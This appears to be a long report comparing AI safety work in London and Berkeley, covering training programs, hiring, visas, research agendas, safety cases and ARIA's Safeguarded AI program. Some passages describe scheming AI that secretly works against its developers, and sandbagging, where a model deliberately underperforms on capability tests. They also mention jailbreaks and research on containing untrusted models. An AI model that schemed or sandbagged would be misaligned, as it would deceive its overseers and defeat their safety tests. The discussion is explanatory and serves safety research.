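It has also become easier to build a career in London without moving away. Tom Reed worked at AISI, testing models before their release, and then at GovAI. He now hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he interviewed Irving about Resolution in summer 2026. All three of Reed's employers hire in London.

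The evidence from organizations' expansion is similarly mixed. AISI has an office in San Francisco, while OpenAI and Anthropic are enlarging theirs in London. 80,000 Hours listed 11 open roles at Apollo Research in August 2026, in Britain and on the American West Coast. BlueDot Impact, one of LISA's tenants, had advertised in February for a community lead in the Bay Area. These groups have not left London, but they are now growing elsewhere too.

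Policy groups are drawn to Washington, where the politicians are. In July 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised for a head of US policy at GovAI, who would lead an "ambitious expansion" in Washington for $170,000 to $205,000 a year. Apollo had also looked for a national security specialist there. The AI Policy Network advertised in March for two people to work in Washington and for a director of donor relations in the Bay Area, where it evidently expected to find donors.

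Higher pay gives people some reason to choose San Francisco, but not an overwhelming one. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a job advertisement for a careers adviser, had a June 2026 application deadline and listed London as the preferred location, with Washington and the Bay Area as alternatives. The salary was £105,000 to £125,000 in London, $150,000 to $180,000 in Washington and $170,000 to $205,000 in San Francisco. Much of the difference would go on rent. One longtime former Bay Area resident in the 2023 discussion refused to move back because of the social scene, the cost, the difficulty of getting around and the homelessness.

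The Bay Area still attracts experienced technical researchers, so by that measure the concentration has not reversed. The evidence is fairly strong, because a well-funded new organization chose Berkeley in 2026 and brought senior people there from the strongest rival center. Whether more researchers now arrive in the Bay Area than leave is much less certain, since people who move to start an organization publish announcements, but those who take a job in London usually don't. Washington probably attracts policy specialists more strongly than the Bay Area does.

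## Who enters safety work through the centers outside the Bay Area?

London and Cambridge now have enough training programs for a newcomer to go from a first reading course to a safety job without leaving England. A typical route starts with an introductory course, then an engineering bootcamp, then a paid research fellowship. Few people follow it exactly, and some go through several programs before they find a job.

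### From a first course to a job

BlueDot Impact, one of LISA's tenants, offers online courses in which beginners read assigned texts and discuss them in small groups. It grew out of the Cambridge reading course that supplied candidates for the first MATS trial. Students in London can also join Impact Research Groups, where small teams spend eight weeks on a research question with help from a mentor. Only two of its five subjects, technical AI safety and AI governance, are about AI, and the others are global health, biosecurity and animal welfare.

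The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a bootcamp that brings just under 30 people at a time to LISA for five weeks of machine learning. Some of its lessons came from Berkeley, as ARENA based an early version on Redwood Research's bootcamp and on a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center.

The research fellowships differ mainly in how much freedom they give people. LASR (London AI Safety Research) Labs puts participants in teams of three or four under an experienced supervisor. They spend a week learning to judge which projects are worth doing, then twelve weeks writing and submitting a paper. Pivotal, another program at LISA, matches each fellow with a mentor for nine weeks. Fellows may write a paper or a policy brief. ERA, in Cambridge, has three tracks, two of them on governance. People who want to specialize in governance can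 also apply for GovAI's fellowships, which usually last about three months.

MATS first used London mainly for its extension phase, in which fellows continue projects they began in the main program. The spring 2024 extension had 36 people, who worked in London, in Berkeley or remotely, and MATS hired staff to manage research in London. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, and the autumn 2026 fellowship takes place in both London and Berkeley.

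| Program | Length | Pay | People per round | Acceptance rate | Outcomes, by its own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 5 weeks | Housing, meals and travel | 26 finished | 5–6% | 6 had safety jobs lined up, all before the course |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | £15,000 | Teams of 3 or 4 | – | 90% of past alumni went into AI safety or security |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | £6,000–£8,000 | About 25 | About 3% | 129 alumni from seven rounds |
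| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000 | – | – | More than 200 fellows so far |
| MATS, summer 2026, all sites | About 10 weeks | Stipend | About 120 | About 5% | 61% of the 2024 extension group in full-time safety work within five months |

Pivotal's pay figure comes from Harvard FAS career services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*, which advertised the previous round. ERA's total comes from its *Alumni outcomes*.

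Pay has risen enough to matter to people who have to cover rent. LASR Labs offered £11,000 for its summer 2026 program and £15,000 for the next one, equivalent to £60,000 a year and not far below the bottom of AISI's usual salary range. ERA's *About the Fellowship* lists a rate equivalent to £52,000 a year, compared with £34,125 for the winter 2026 round, though the earlier fellows also got free housing. ARENA covers people's costs while they study but does not replace a salary.

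### ARENA's summer 2026 class

ARENA looks for people who program well and are likely to work on safety rather than ordinary AI development. It has to ask about their plans because the course teaches skills that any AI company would pay for. For the class that ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, ARENA received 571 applications, its most so far, and used a coding test and interviews to choose among them. It gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. 35 fits better, since eight people could not come and 27 started. One of the 27 left partway through.

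Of the 26 who finished, eight had already been working on AI safety or taking part in another fellowship, and eight were doctoral students. Only one came directly from a software engineering job, compared with seven in ARENA's January and February 2026 class. The summer class included people trained in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

The first week is a refresher on neural networks, and two people skipped it. In the second, participants build a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and learn interpretability methods. The third week is on reinforcement learning, and in the fourth they write evaluations with Inspect, AISI's testing software. They spend the last week on a short project of their own and on career advice. For most of the course they program in pairs, and an algorithm matches partners using their daily feedback.

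ARENA measured learning by asking participants to rate their own skills out of 10, before the first day and again on the last. Average confidence rose from 3.7 to about 6.4 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. Confidence in particular tasks rose more. For example, confidence in building one standard type of reinforcement learning agent went from 3.3 to 7.9.

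These numbers probably reflect real learning, since people who spend a week building such agents are likely to learn something about them. But they are self-ratings by people who had enjoyed the course and took no exam. To check for one source of error, ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought they had been about right, but a sizable minority said they had underestimated themselves, so the ratings overstate that group's improvement. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so adding a short machine learning test at the start and end of the course would take little extra work.

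Participants also guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, compared with four weeks in the course. Their guess was 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning but only 1.3 for evaluations, hardly longer than the course spent on that topic. One participant said the course had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", and that speed was not the main benefit.

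ARENA has less to report about jobs. Six participants had full-time safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had them before the course began. Another six were in the middle of a hiring process. Two of these processes had started because the person was at ARENA or LISA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither person had a job yet. Eight more participants were applying, five planned to apply later, and one planned to work where AI safety meets biosecurity. ARENA's report came out too soon after the course to show how many of the applicants got jobs.

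### Would they have found safety jobs anyway?

The other programs have the same problem. LASR Labs selects people who want to join a technical safety team within a year and can already do research or engineering. If 90% of them end up in the field, some would surely have done so without LASR. The 90% figure covers both safety and security, and LASR's list of destinations includes doctoral programs as well as jobs.

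The same person can also appear in several programs' results. Someone who takes ARENA, spends a summer at LASR, joins MATS and is then hired by Apollo Research could count as a success for all three programs, even if only one of them changed the person's career. Adding up the programs' alumni would therefore overstate how many people they have brought into the field.

Pivotal's fellows rate the program 8.8 out of 10, but Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

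A fairer test would follow people who nearly got in. MATS (2026) made about 120 offers for its summer fellowship and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. Comparing where the two groups were working two years later would give a rough idea of what the fellowship adds, though the people with offers would have looked slightly stronger from the start. ARENA could make a similar comparison using the people it accepted who couldn't attend. Eight such people are too few to support a conclusion, but several years of cases might be enough.

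### Age, sex and education

There is little public data on who takes part. ARENA publishes more than most programs. The closest thing to a Bay Area comparison is an unsigned analysis of MATS applications, apparently written largely by AI. It combines all of MATS's sites, but most MATS fellows work in Berkeley.

ARENA and MATS look similar in their share of women. Women made up 7 of the 26 people in ARENA's summer class and 10 of the 29 in its winter class, or 31% overall. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that women were 28% of the summer 2026 applicants whom mentors judged good enough. With such small classes, that difference is far too small to be meaningful.

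The gender imbalance at MATS starts in the applicant pool. Over its last four cohorts, about 8% of both female and male applicants met the mentors' bar, but more than twice as many men applied. Recruiting more female applicants would therefore probably narrow the gap more than changing how MATS selects applicants. Women's share of applicants who gave their gender rose from 24% to 31% over the same cohorts.

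Education is harder to compare. Twelve of ARENA's 26 summer participants held or were working toward a doctorate, but only seven of the 29 in the winter class did. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* puts the doctoral share of applicants at 28% for the cohort before summer 2026 and 8% for summer 2026. The education figures for the summer 2026 round add up to only 75%, so missing answers are a more likely explanation for the drop than a real decline. The MATS figures also cover applicants, who may differ from the people the program admits. The available data can't show whether London attracts more academic newcomers than Berkeley does.

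Most participants are fairly young. The vast majority of ARENA's winter class were between their mid-twenties and early thirties, and the summer class was similar. The fellowships take some people outside that range. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* mentions an 18-year-old computer science student and a software engineer with 20 years of experience. LASR's past participants include engineers who had spent a decade at Google and chemists who had never worked on AI safety.

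ARENA's summer participants came from Britain, the European Union, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, and its winter list also included Russia and Turkey. ARENA doesn't report how many came from each place, so most may still have come from Europe and North America.

A particular aim of the essay arguing for more AI safety centers was to help mid-career engineers who can't move to Berkeley. The British programs help only some of them. An engineer from Manchester no longer needs to go to California, but still has to spend five weeks in London for ARENA or thirteen for LASR, and may have to give up a job to do it. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes an alternative, a 14-week part-time course for people who can't leave their work, studies or families to go abroad. Its students miss the lunches at LISA, where ARENA's participants repeatedly said they learned the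 most about the field, but a parent with a full-time job might be able to finish the course.

### Who can get a visa?

Immigration rules have shaped the London programs from the start. Fox and colleagues, who set up LISA, wrote that MATS kept bringing groups to London partly because Britain's requirements were easier to meet than America's.

Under the programs' terms for 2026 and 2027, foreign applicants will find more visa help in England than in the United States, unless they can get into MATS. LASR Labs helps foreigners apply for a visa under the Government Authorised Exchange program, which covers approved schemes for training, research and work experience, and ERA also offers visa support. In Boston, CBAI accepts only people who already have permission to work in the United States. MATS offers immigration support for Berkeley, so a foreign applicant who can get in has a reasonable chance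 of training in either country.

Staying in Britain is harder than training there. The exchange visa is temporary and does not let its holder take a permanent job, so a LASR participant who gets an offer from a London employer will usually need that employer to sponsor a different visa. Google DeepMind can do that easily, but a new nonprofit with four staff may never have done it. AISI is even harder to join because it usually requires five years' residence.

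Some people go from the United States to Britain. Pivotal recruited through Harvard's careers office and offered to help with travel. American participants need permission to work in Britain, which they would not need at home.

### Biologists, hackers and professors

Governments hire many people who would never have applied to ARENA. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, including their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. A bootcamp graduate can build the software that puts questions to a model, but judging whether the answers would help someone make a pathogen requires laboratory experience, and designing a realistic network for the model to attack requires a security specialist.

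AISI also studies how AI influences people, which requires social scientists. Its research director, Chris Summerfield, was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford before the government hired him. He and the other professors who joined in 2023 already had reputations in their own fields and could return to a university if they disagreed with AISI. That made them freer to say that the AI safety community's favorite idea is wrong than a 25-year-old whose mentor, landlord and next employer all belong to that community.

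Other governments have brought in similar people. Many of the technical staff in the EU AI Office's safety unit come from cybersecurity, and the Horizon fellowship places engineers and scientists in government offices in Washington. Most of them probably see AI safety as one part of a career in security or public service.

Universities bring in people at both ends of an academic career. Established scientists such as Bengio can redirect a whole laboratory, and their students often follow. CSER's master's course attracts younger people who are interested in several kinds of catastrophe. Pivotal is trying something similar outside the universities with a nine-week biodefense fellowship at LISA, advertised for at least 20 people (Pivotal, 2026). Applicants did not need a background in biology, and engineers, founders and policy researchers were all welcome. The fellowship adds people to work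 on catastrophic risk, though most of them won't be AI safety researchers.

### Is it still the same small circle?

Transformer criticizes AI safety as insular in London as well as the Bay Area. It reports that some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and spend time online with few people outside them. Until quite recently, many academics kept their distance. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard's Kempner Institute, compared their suspicion to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

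The complaint is partly about the quality of the research. Transformer also reports that some natural language processing researchers are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Another group of researchers took seriously the danger of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, but wanted better evidence. They compared studies of scheming to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, and worried that a small, overlapping set of authors, all concerned about rogue AI, might be too quick to see it in ambiguous results.

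LASR has a good answer to the first of these charges. It requires every team to submit a paper and says that half of the papers from its spring 2025 group got into NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Three-quarters of the people in the 2024 MATS extension published something, and more than half of those who published had work accepted at a conference. Reviewers at these conferences don't have to share the community's assumptions. They can miss flaws, but they are more likely than a friend at LISA to know if a method has already been published.

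ARENA deliberately advertises its course through what it calls "relatively narrow channels", including the 80,000 Hours job board, safety groups' own channels and its mailing list, so that most applicants already know something about AI safety. This is a sensible way to avoid training engineers who will go on to build more powerful models, but it also makes people outside the network less likely to hear about the course. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant. The reward could bring in people from outside the network if, for example, a chemistry professor recommends someone, but the people most likely to see the offer already read the Effective Altruism Forum.

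Some programs are advertised more widely. Nawab (2026) advertised LASR on the mailing list of Women in Machine Learning, which has no particular link to AI safety. Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)* advertised ERA, which takes people of any background, to students in Egypt. These advertisements don't show who applied or got in, and neither program publishes figures on how participants first heard of it.

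Contacts may also help people once they apply. The MATS analysis found that a reference from an AI safety organization predicted selection more strongly than any other type of reference. It predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly, and most of that link disappeared once the analysis accounted for other information. You would expect this if knowing the right people helped applicants more than it should. But mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, so the ratings leave out weak applicants who had no reference and were rejected. This makes almost any selection measure look less predictive than it is.

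The people who teach and supervise in London are also closely connected. Callum McDougall founded ARENA, works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has supervised a LASR team and was on LISA's first advisory board. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn was on the same board and spoke twice to ARENA's summer class, once about careers. Coefficient Giving pays for ARENA and has supported LISA and MATS. These connections help newcomers, who can meet a possible employer at lunch. They also mean that newcomers with no views on AI safety, such as a particle physicist changing fields, will mostly learn them from the same people as everyone else.

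The MATS alumni in the 2025 survey valued the network almost as much as the training. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills as a way the program had helped them, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor.

The London programs have clearly enlarged the safety network, but it is less clear that they have made it more open. They bring in physicists, engineers and students who had never worked on safety, but they tend to choose people who already know about the field and then introduce them to the same funders and mentors. Government hiring has done more to bring in people with loyalties outside the network. It is still not fully separate from the network, since AISI researchers supervise LASR teams and AISI has hired LASR alumni.

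## Do London and Berkeley pursue different research agendas?

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* claims that safety work in Britain and the Bay Area already has "distinct identities and priorities", and that the resulting debate improves both. The essay gives no data. Identity is hard to measure, but anyone can compare priorities, because most organizations describe what they work on and publish some of the results. If the claim is right, organizations in London should concentrate on different subjects from organizations of the same kind in Berkeley. They need to be of the same kind because a government testing body and a university laboratory would have different priorities even in the same city.

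### What twelve organizations work on

The table below covers the work of six organizations in each city from November 2024 to autumn 2026. A tick means that a subject is clearly part of the organization's work. A blank is weaker evidence, since a group may work on a subject without publicizing it.

In these headings, alignment theory means mathematical or conceptual work on why a trained system would pursue the goals its developers intended. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification in every case, including untested ones.

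| City | Organization | Evaluations | Interpretability | Alignment theory | Safety cases | Policy | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | AISI | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| London | Google DeepMind's safety team | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| London | Apollo Research | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| London | GovAI (founded in Oxford) | | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| London | ControlAI | | | | | ✓ | |
| London | ARIA | | | | | | ✓ |
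| Berkeley | METR | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |
| Berkeley | Redwood Research | | | | ✓ | | |
| Berkeley | MIRI | | | | | ✓ | |
| Berkeley | CHAI | | | ✓ | | | |
| Berkeley | Alignment Research Center | | | ✓ | | | |
| Berkeley | Resolution | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |

The gap is widest for safety cases, which four organizations work on in London and only one, Redwood, in Berkeley. London also has more evaluation and policy work, while Berkeley has more alignment theory. But with only twelve organizations, these differences could be due to chance. If the five that work on safety cases were picked at random from the twelve, they would split four to one or more unevenly about 24% of the time.

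The gap also depends on which organizations are in the table. Adding Anthropic would give the Bay Area a second organization that has published on safety cases, and more interpretability work. The ticks don't reflect size, so AISI counts the same as a small nonprofit. The table also leaves out research that AISI and Redwood both do on how to contain AI models that nobody fully trusts.

Research priorities within a city can change more over time than they differ between cities. MIRI spent most of its history on mathematical theory and now works on policy, so the same table for 2015 would have shown quite different priorities for Berkeley.

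### From reactors and gas platforms to AI

British safety law tends to set goals and leave companies to decide how to meet them. A company then has to explain why its methods are good enough, and this explanation is called a safety case. NCC Group (2026), a British security firm, traces safety cases to the official report on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform where 167 people died in 1988. The operator had kept pumping gas after workers discovered a fire. Offshore operators now have to submit a safety case.

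The practice is older than that. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its first formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They also cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of Britain's military aircraft had safety cases in one standard notation, which diagrams the argument from a main claim, through smaller claims, to the evidence.

For years, the engineers who wrote safety cases had little to do with people who worried about superintelligence. Francis Rhys Ward's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), a University of York blog post, describes two groups that both called their work AI safety. One tried to show that real autonomous machines met safety requirements, and the other studied the goals of future systems. Both groups had members in Britain and the United States. Ward found safety engineers at York and at Johns Hopkins University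 in Baltimore, and his examples of the other group included FHI, DeepMind, MIRI, CHAI and OpenAI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), some of the first people to propose structured safety cases still called themselves outsiders to AI research.

The idea of safety cases for advanced AI came partly from the United States. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), who were affiliated with Harvard, Cambridge University in England and the Center for AI Policy in Washington, published an early framework, *Safety Cases*, that March. British organizations quickly took up the idea. In August 2024 AISI said it wanted to be a hub for research on safety case "sketches", partial arguments about models more advanced than any that existed. That October, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), recommended safety cases for both company policy and government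 regulation.

The finished safety case is also supposed to be useful after a model's release. AISI gives the example of a company that discovers a jailbreak (a way around its model's safeguards) on social media. The response team could check whether the safety case already accounted for such an attack and decide whether the safeguards needed to be stronger.

### An argument that a model can't help hackers

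AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with GovAI in November 2024, sets out the simplest kind of safety case, in which the developer argues that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Developers already rely on this reasoning whenever they cite a capability test as evidence of safety, but they rarely spell out the steps.

In AISI's example, the main claim is that releasing the model would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The developer supports it as follows:

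1. Divide the risk into specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, someone without technical expertise might use the model to find and exploit a weakness in critical national infrastructure.
2. Concentrate on the easiest threats, since a model that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones.
3. Choose capture-the-flag challenges to stand in for each threat, and justify the choice with expert advice or experiments.
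4. Test the model on the challenges, and show that the tests brought out its best performance. The testers may have used the model badly, or it may have deliberately done worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

If the model does badly enough and every step of the argument is sound, the main claim follows. But a critic can accept the scores and still reject the conclusion. If a model failed fifty challenges that all involved websites, for example, the result would be a poor guide to whether it could attack a power station's control software, and the argument would fail at the third step.

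AISI warned that such an argument becomes less convincing as a model's scores approach the level its developer considers dangerous. This happened within a year and a half. After AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, nobody could plausibly argue that it was incapable of a serious attack. A safety case for a model like that has to rely on its safeguards or on limits on who can use it, and both are harder to assess than a low test score.

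Safety cases have also become less central at AISI. Geoffrey Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that they took up roughly 80% of his technical advising at first. AISI later split its Safety Case Team into several teams, and by the end Irving specialized in alignment.

### Critics in York and Berkeley

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly cover whether a finished model passes its tests. The three argue that an aircraft's safety comes from decisions engineers make throughout its development, so nobody would call it safe merely because it hadn't crashed during testing. They also find a mistake in AISI's cyber argument, where AISI cites evidence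 for its claim that the model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim.

Their own example begins with a list of events that could cause harm, such as a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer would record that the training data includes relevant knowledge, and that there is too much data to remove all of that knowledge. Training on human feedback makes the model less likely to share it, and training the model to reason about safety rules could reduce the risk further. A named person or body then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulation allows a company to stop reducing a risk when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

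The criticism is partly fair. A developer who knows that a training method rewards deception should have to say so in the safety case, even if the finished model passes every test. But AISI never claimed its template was complete, and said a full case would also cover matters such as a company's safety culture. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because engineers can explain why a wing holds, while nobody can predict a language model's behaviour from a record of its training. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) acknowledges that giving AI tasks such as driving or medical diagnosis challenges engineering standards that assume a high degree of control.

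Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood in Berkeley, raises a different objection in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025). If a company built AI that outperformed the best human experts within four years, he sees a less than 20% chance that it could make a convincing case that it posed very little existential risk, such as 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that all the main evidence about scheming will look reassuring. Even then, he might put the probability of scheming at about 3%, which is twelve times his limit, before counting other dangers such as theft of the model. He also doubts that a company would stop work for years because it couldn't write a good enough argument. He therefore prefers tests that could produce clear evidence of danger to tests that are useful only in a safety case. These numbers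 are one researcher's guesses, but his main point does not depend on their exact values.

Feakins and colleagues note that Greenblatt also worries about the effect on researchers who have to argue that a model is safe. They share his dislike of documents that just justify a decision already made, though they would improve safety cases and he would put less effort into them. On this point, the Berkeley researcher and the British academics are closer to each other than to the early work at AISI.

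### ARIA's attempt to prove that AI is safe

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency in London that funds ambitious research, runs a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad, was its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed that people should work with frontier AI systems to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI systems act only within agreed limits.

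ARIA (2024) gave the example of balancing an electricity grid. Engineers would build a mathematical model of the grid and write down a safety requirement, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. An AI system would then propose a method for controlling the grid, with a proof that the method met the requirement. If the proof failed a check, the gatekeeper would not let the AI system act.

The proof can be a "certificate", a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, which behaves somewhat like energy. It gives every state of the system a number, V, which is zero in the normal state and positive in all others. If V always falls when the system is away from its normal state, the system will return to normal after a disturbance. An AI can search for a suitable function, and nobody has to trust the AI if a simple, reliable program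 checks the answer.

However, the proof applies to the mathematical model, not the grid itself. If the engineers forgot that a storm could bring down two power lines at once, there might still be a blackout even though the proof is valid. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann accepts that people will have to examine the specifications and assumptions carefully. Part of the program develops ways to help them.

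### How the plan changed

ARIA originally planned to pay for specialized AI that could do this work. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation* (2025) offered one organization an £18 million grant to host all the machine learning research. ARIA canceled the grant that November, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA put the £18 million into software tools for proof and verification instead.

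ARIA also changed the program's planned uses, dropping a second round of projects on physical systems and making cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the program started from the idea that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which events proved wrong. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added in the revised plan that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove that software and hardware are secure, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. The program is due to end in late 2027.

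The new plan is easier to achieve, but it has less to do with alignment. The gatekeeper was supposed to make powerful AI safe to use, while a verified firewall keeps out attackers, human or machine. Better defenses would still be valuable if AI systems became dangerous, but they would not stop a company from training one with bad goals.

Formal verification is not particularly British either. ARIA's best precedent is a program at DARPA, the American military research agency. Software from that program withstood determined attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA program, is now ARIA's chief executive. Government money therefore explains this work in London better than any local way of thinking about AI does.

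### The city or the employer?

Irving has worked in both companies and government. When he left DeepMind for AISI, he thought that most of the safety research he cared about was better suited to companies, which have the newest models and the most computing power. He now calls that "a bad take". Some research does go most smoothly inside a company, especially if it requires very large training runs or full access to a model's internal workings, but people there can start to believe that no other research matters. He argues that similar tastes and "a dose of groupthink" lead companies to try a fairly narrow range of strategies.

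Resolution, the organization he later co-founded, makes a stronger version of the argument. Its founders say that company safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They want more theory, because a model that behaves well in tests may not do so on long tasks in the real world. They were recruiting staff and raising money when they wrote this, so they had an incentive to emphasize what companies neglect. Still, Irving was correcting his own earlier opinion, and he admits that none of the alternatives is very likely to work by itself.

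If he is right, companies in different cities should resemble each other more than they resemble their neighbors, and they mostly do. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both work on interpretability, test their models for dangerous abilities and refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's safety team hires in both London and the Bay Area, and nothing suggests that it gives the two offices opposing agendas.

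Other kinds of organization have counterparts across the Atlantic. Apollo in London and METR in Berkeley both test companies' models from outside, and ControlAI and MIRI both campaign against the development of superintelligence. In each case, the kind of organization is a better guide to its agenda than its city.

AISI and ARIA have no equivalent in Berkeley, because national governments put such bodies in or near their capitals. Excluding those two, three of the four London organizations in the table work on safety cases, compared with one of six in Berkeley. AISI, rather than local preference, probably explains some of that difference. GovAI helped write AISI's template, and Apollo was one of AISI's early research partners. Redwood, the one Berkeley organization with a tick for safety cases, was also an early partner, so AISI influenced its work too.

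### Access, money and people who move

Access to models affects what researchers can study. A mathematician can prove a theorem about training without seeing the newest models, but a group that measures dangerous abilities needs the model itself. This may help explain why independent groups such as the Alignment Research Center do theory. Access doesn't distinguish London from Berkeley very well, though, because companies can give it to testers almost anywhere. Nationality may matter more than distance, as AISI found in September 2026 when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models. Resolution also expects that independent groups will need expensive security before companies share their best models, which would apply equally in both cities.

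London and Berkeley both depend heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving, which should make the two cities more alike. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records a two-year grant of $1.25 million to that Berkeley nonprofit in 2022, and the same funder has supported LISA and ARENA in London. Its largest grant for theory went more recently to Resolution, whose *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million guaranteed and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

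That grant is worth considerably more than ARIA's whole program, and Coefficient Giving was to be Resolution's only funder at first. If Coefficient Giving had chosen a London organization instead, theory might now look like a British specialty. Public funders can also support researchers abroad. According to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first grants from AISI's Alignment Project went to researchers in eight countries.

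Researchers who move between the two cities are the clearest evidence against a fixed local agenda. AISI's alignment team studied, among other things, how AI systems might debate each other so that a person could judge their answers. Several members then joined Resolution, which plans to combine such methods with Timaeus's mathematical work on how neural networks learn. Resolution accounts for one of Berkeley's ticks for alignment theory, but some of its staff were working on theory in London a few months earlier.

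Even researchers who stay in one city often work with colleagues in the other. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, David Lindner of Google DeepMind and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood co-wrote, with others, a 2024 paper on safety cases for models that might scheme. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a post by a member of Apollo, thanks Shlegeris and Greenblatt for comments. Counting a paper like the one on scheming for only one city would make the two cities' agendas look more different than they are.

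### What is left of the difference

A modest difference between the cities remains, mainly in safety cases. The type of employer explains more of the differences in the table than the city does, but it doesn't fully explain why Google DeepMind, Apollo and GovAI all work on safety cases while most of the Berkeley groups don't. British regulation is a plausible reason, because officials in London already knew of industries in which a company has to justify its safety to a regulator, and they could apply the same idea to AI.

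The usefulness of a safety case also depends on who will read it. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of opinions, includes the argument that such documents help researchers and policymakers work together. This appeals more to someone who advises ministers than to someone who expects companies to race ahead without effective regulation. Greenblatt says that a more optimistic view of regulation could change his conclusion, so part of his disagreement with AISI is about what governments will do.

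The case for a distinct British agenda in formal verification is weaker, because it depends on one program with an end date. Berkeley leads in alignment theory, but its lead grew in 2026 because of one large grant and a few people who moved. A fairer test would count every safety paper from both cities over several years, divide the credit among co-authors and compare only employers of the same kind. It could also track whether people such as Irving change their research when they change cities or only when they change employers.

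## What happened to rationalist social communities outside Berkeley?

Rationalist groups outside Berkeley have kept meeting, but there is little sign that nearby AI safety jobs have made them larger. Two of the biggest gatherings outside the Bay Area are in Berlin and New York, and neither city is a major center for safety work. London has far more safety jobs, but its rationalists have a monthly reading group and two larger meetups a year.

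Unlike a center for safety work, which needs employers, a social community needs people willing to host and friendships that don't depend on a job. A researcher who leaves Apollo may lose a desk at LISA but can still go to meetups. Some rationalists live together in what they call group houses. Many meet in December for a winter solstice ceremony of songs and speeches, which is a bit like a church service, though the people attending don't share a creed.

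### A visitor's view of London

In August 2023 a visitor to London commented online that the city had surprisingly little rationalist social life compared with the Bay Area, even though plenty of Londoners read LessWrong and the city's effective altruists seemed active. The visitor said that people who simply turned up in the Bay Area soon got invitations to interesting events every week, which didn't happen in London.

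The visitor suggested three explanations and didn't know how much weight to give each. Berkeley had a head start. It also had Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Berkeley venue Lighthaven, while Britain had effective altruist organizations but nothing similar for rationalists. The third explanation was that British people might be culturally different, for example less weird. This is one person's impression, and a visitor rarely sees the dinners that friends hold at home.

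London has a rationalist group that usually meets monthly in the east or center of the city to discuss a few readings, and it welcomes anyone who thinks its members sound interesting. *2025-10-12* (philh, 2025) announced that the next meetup would be in the organizer's newly bought flat near Bethnal Green.

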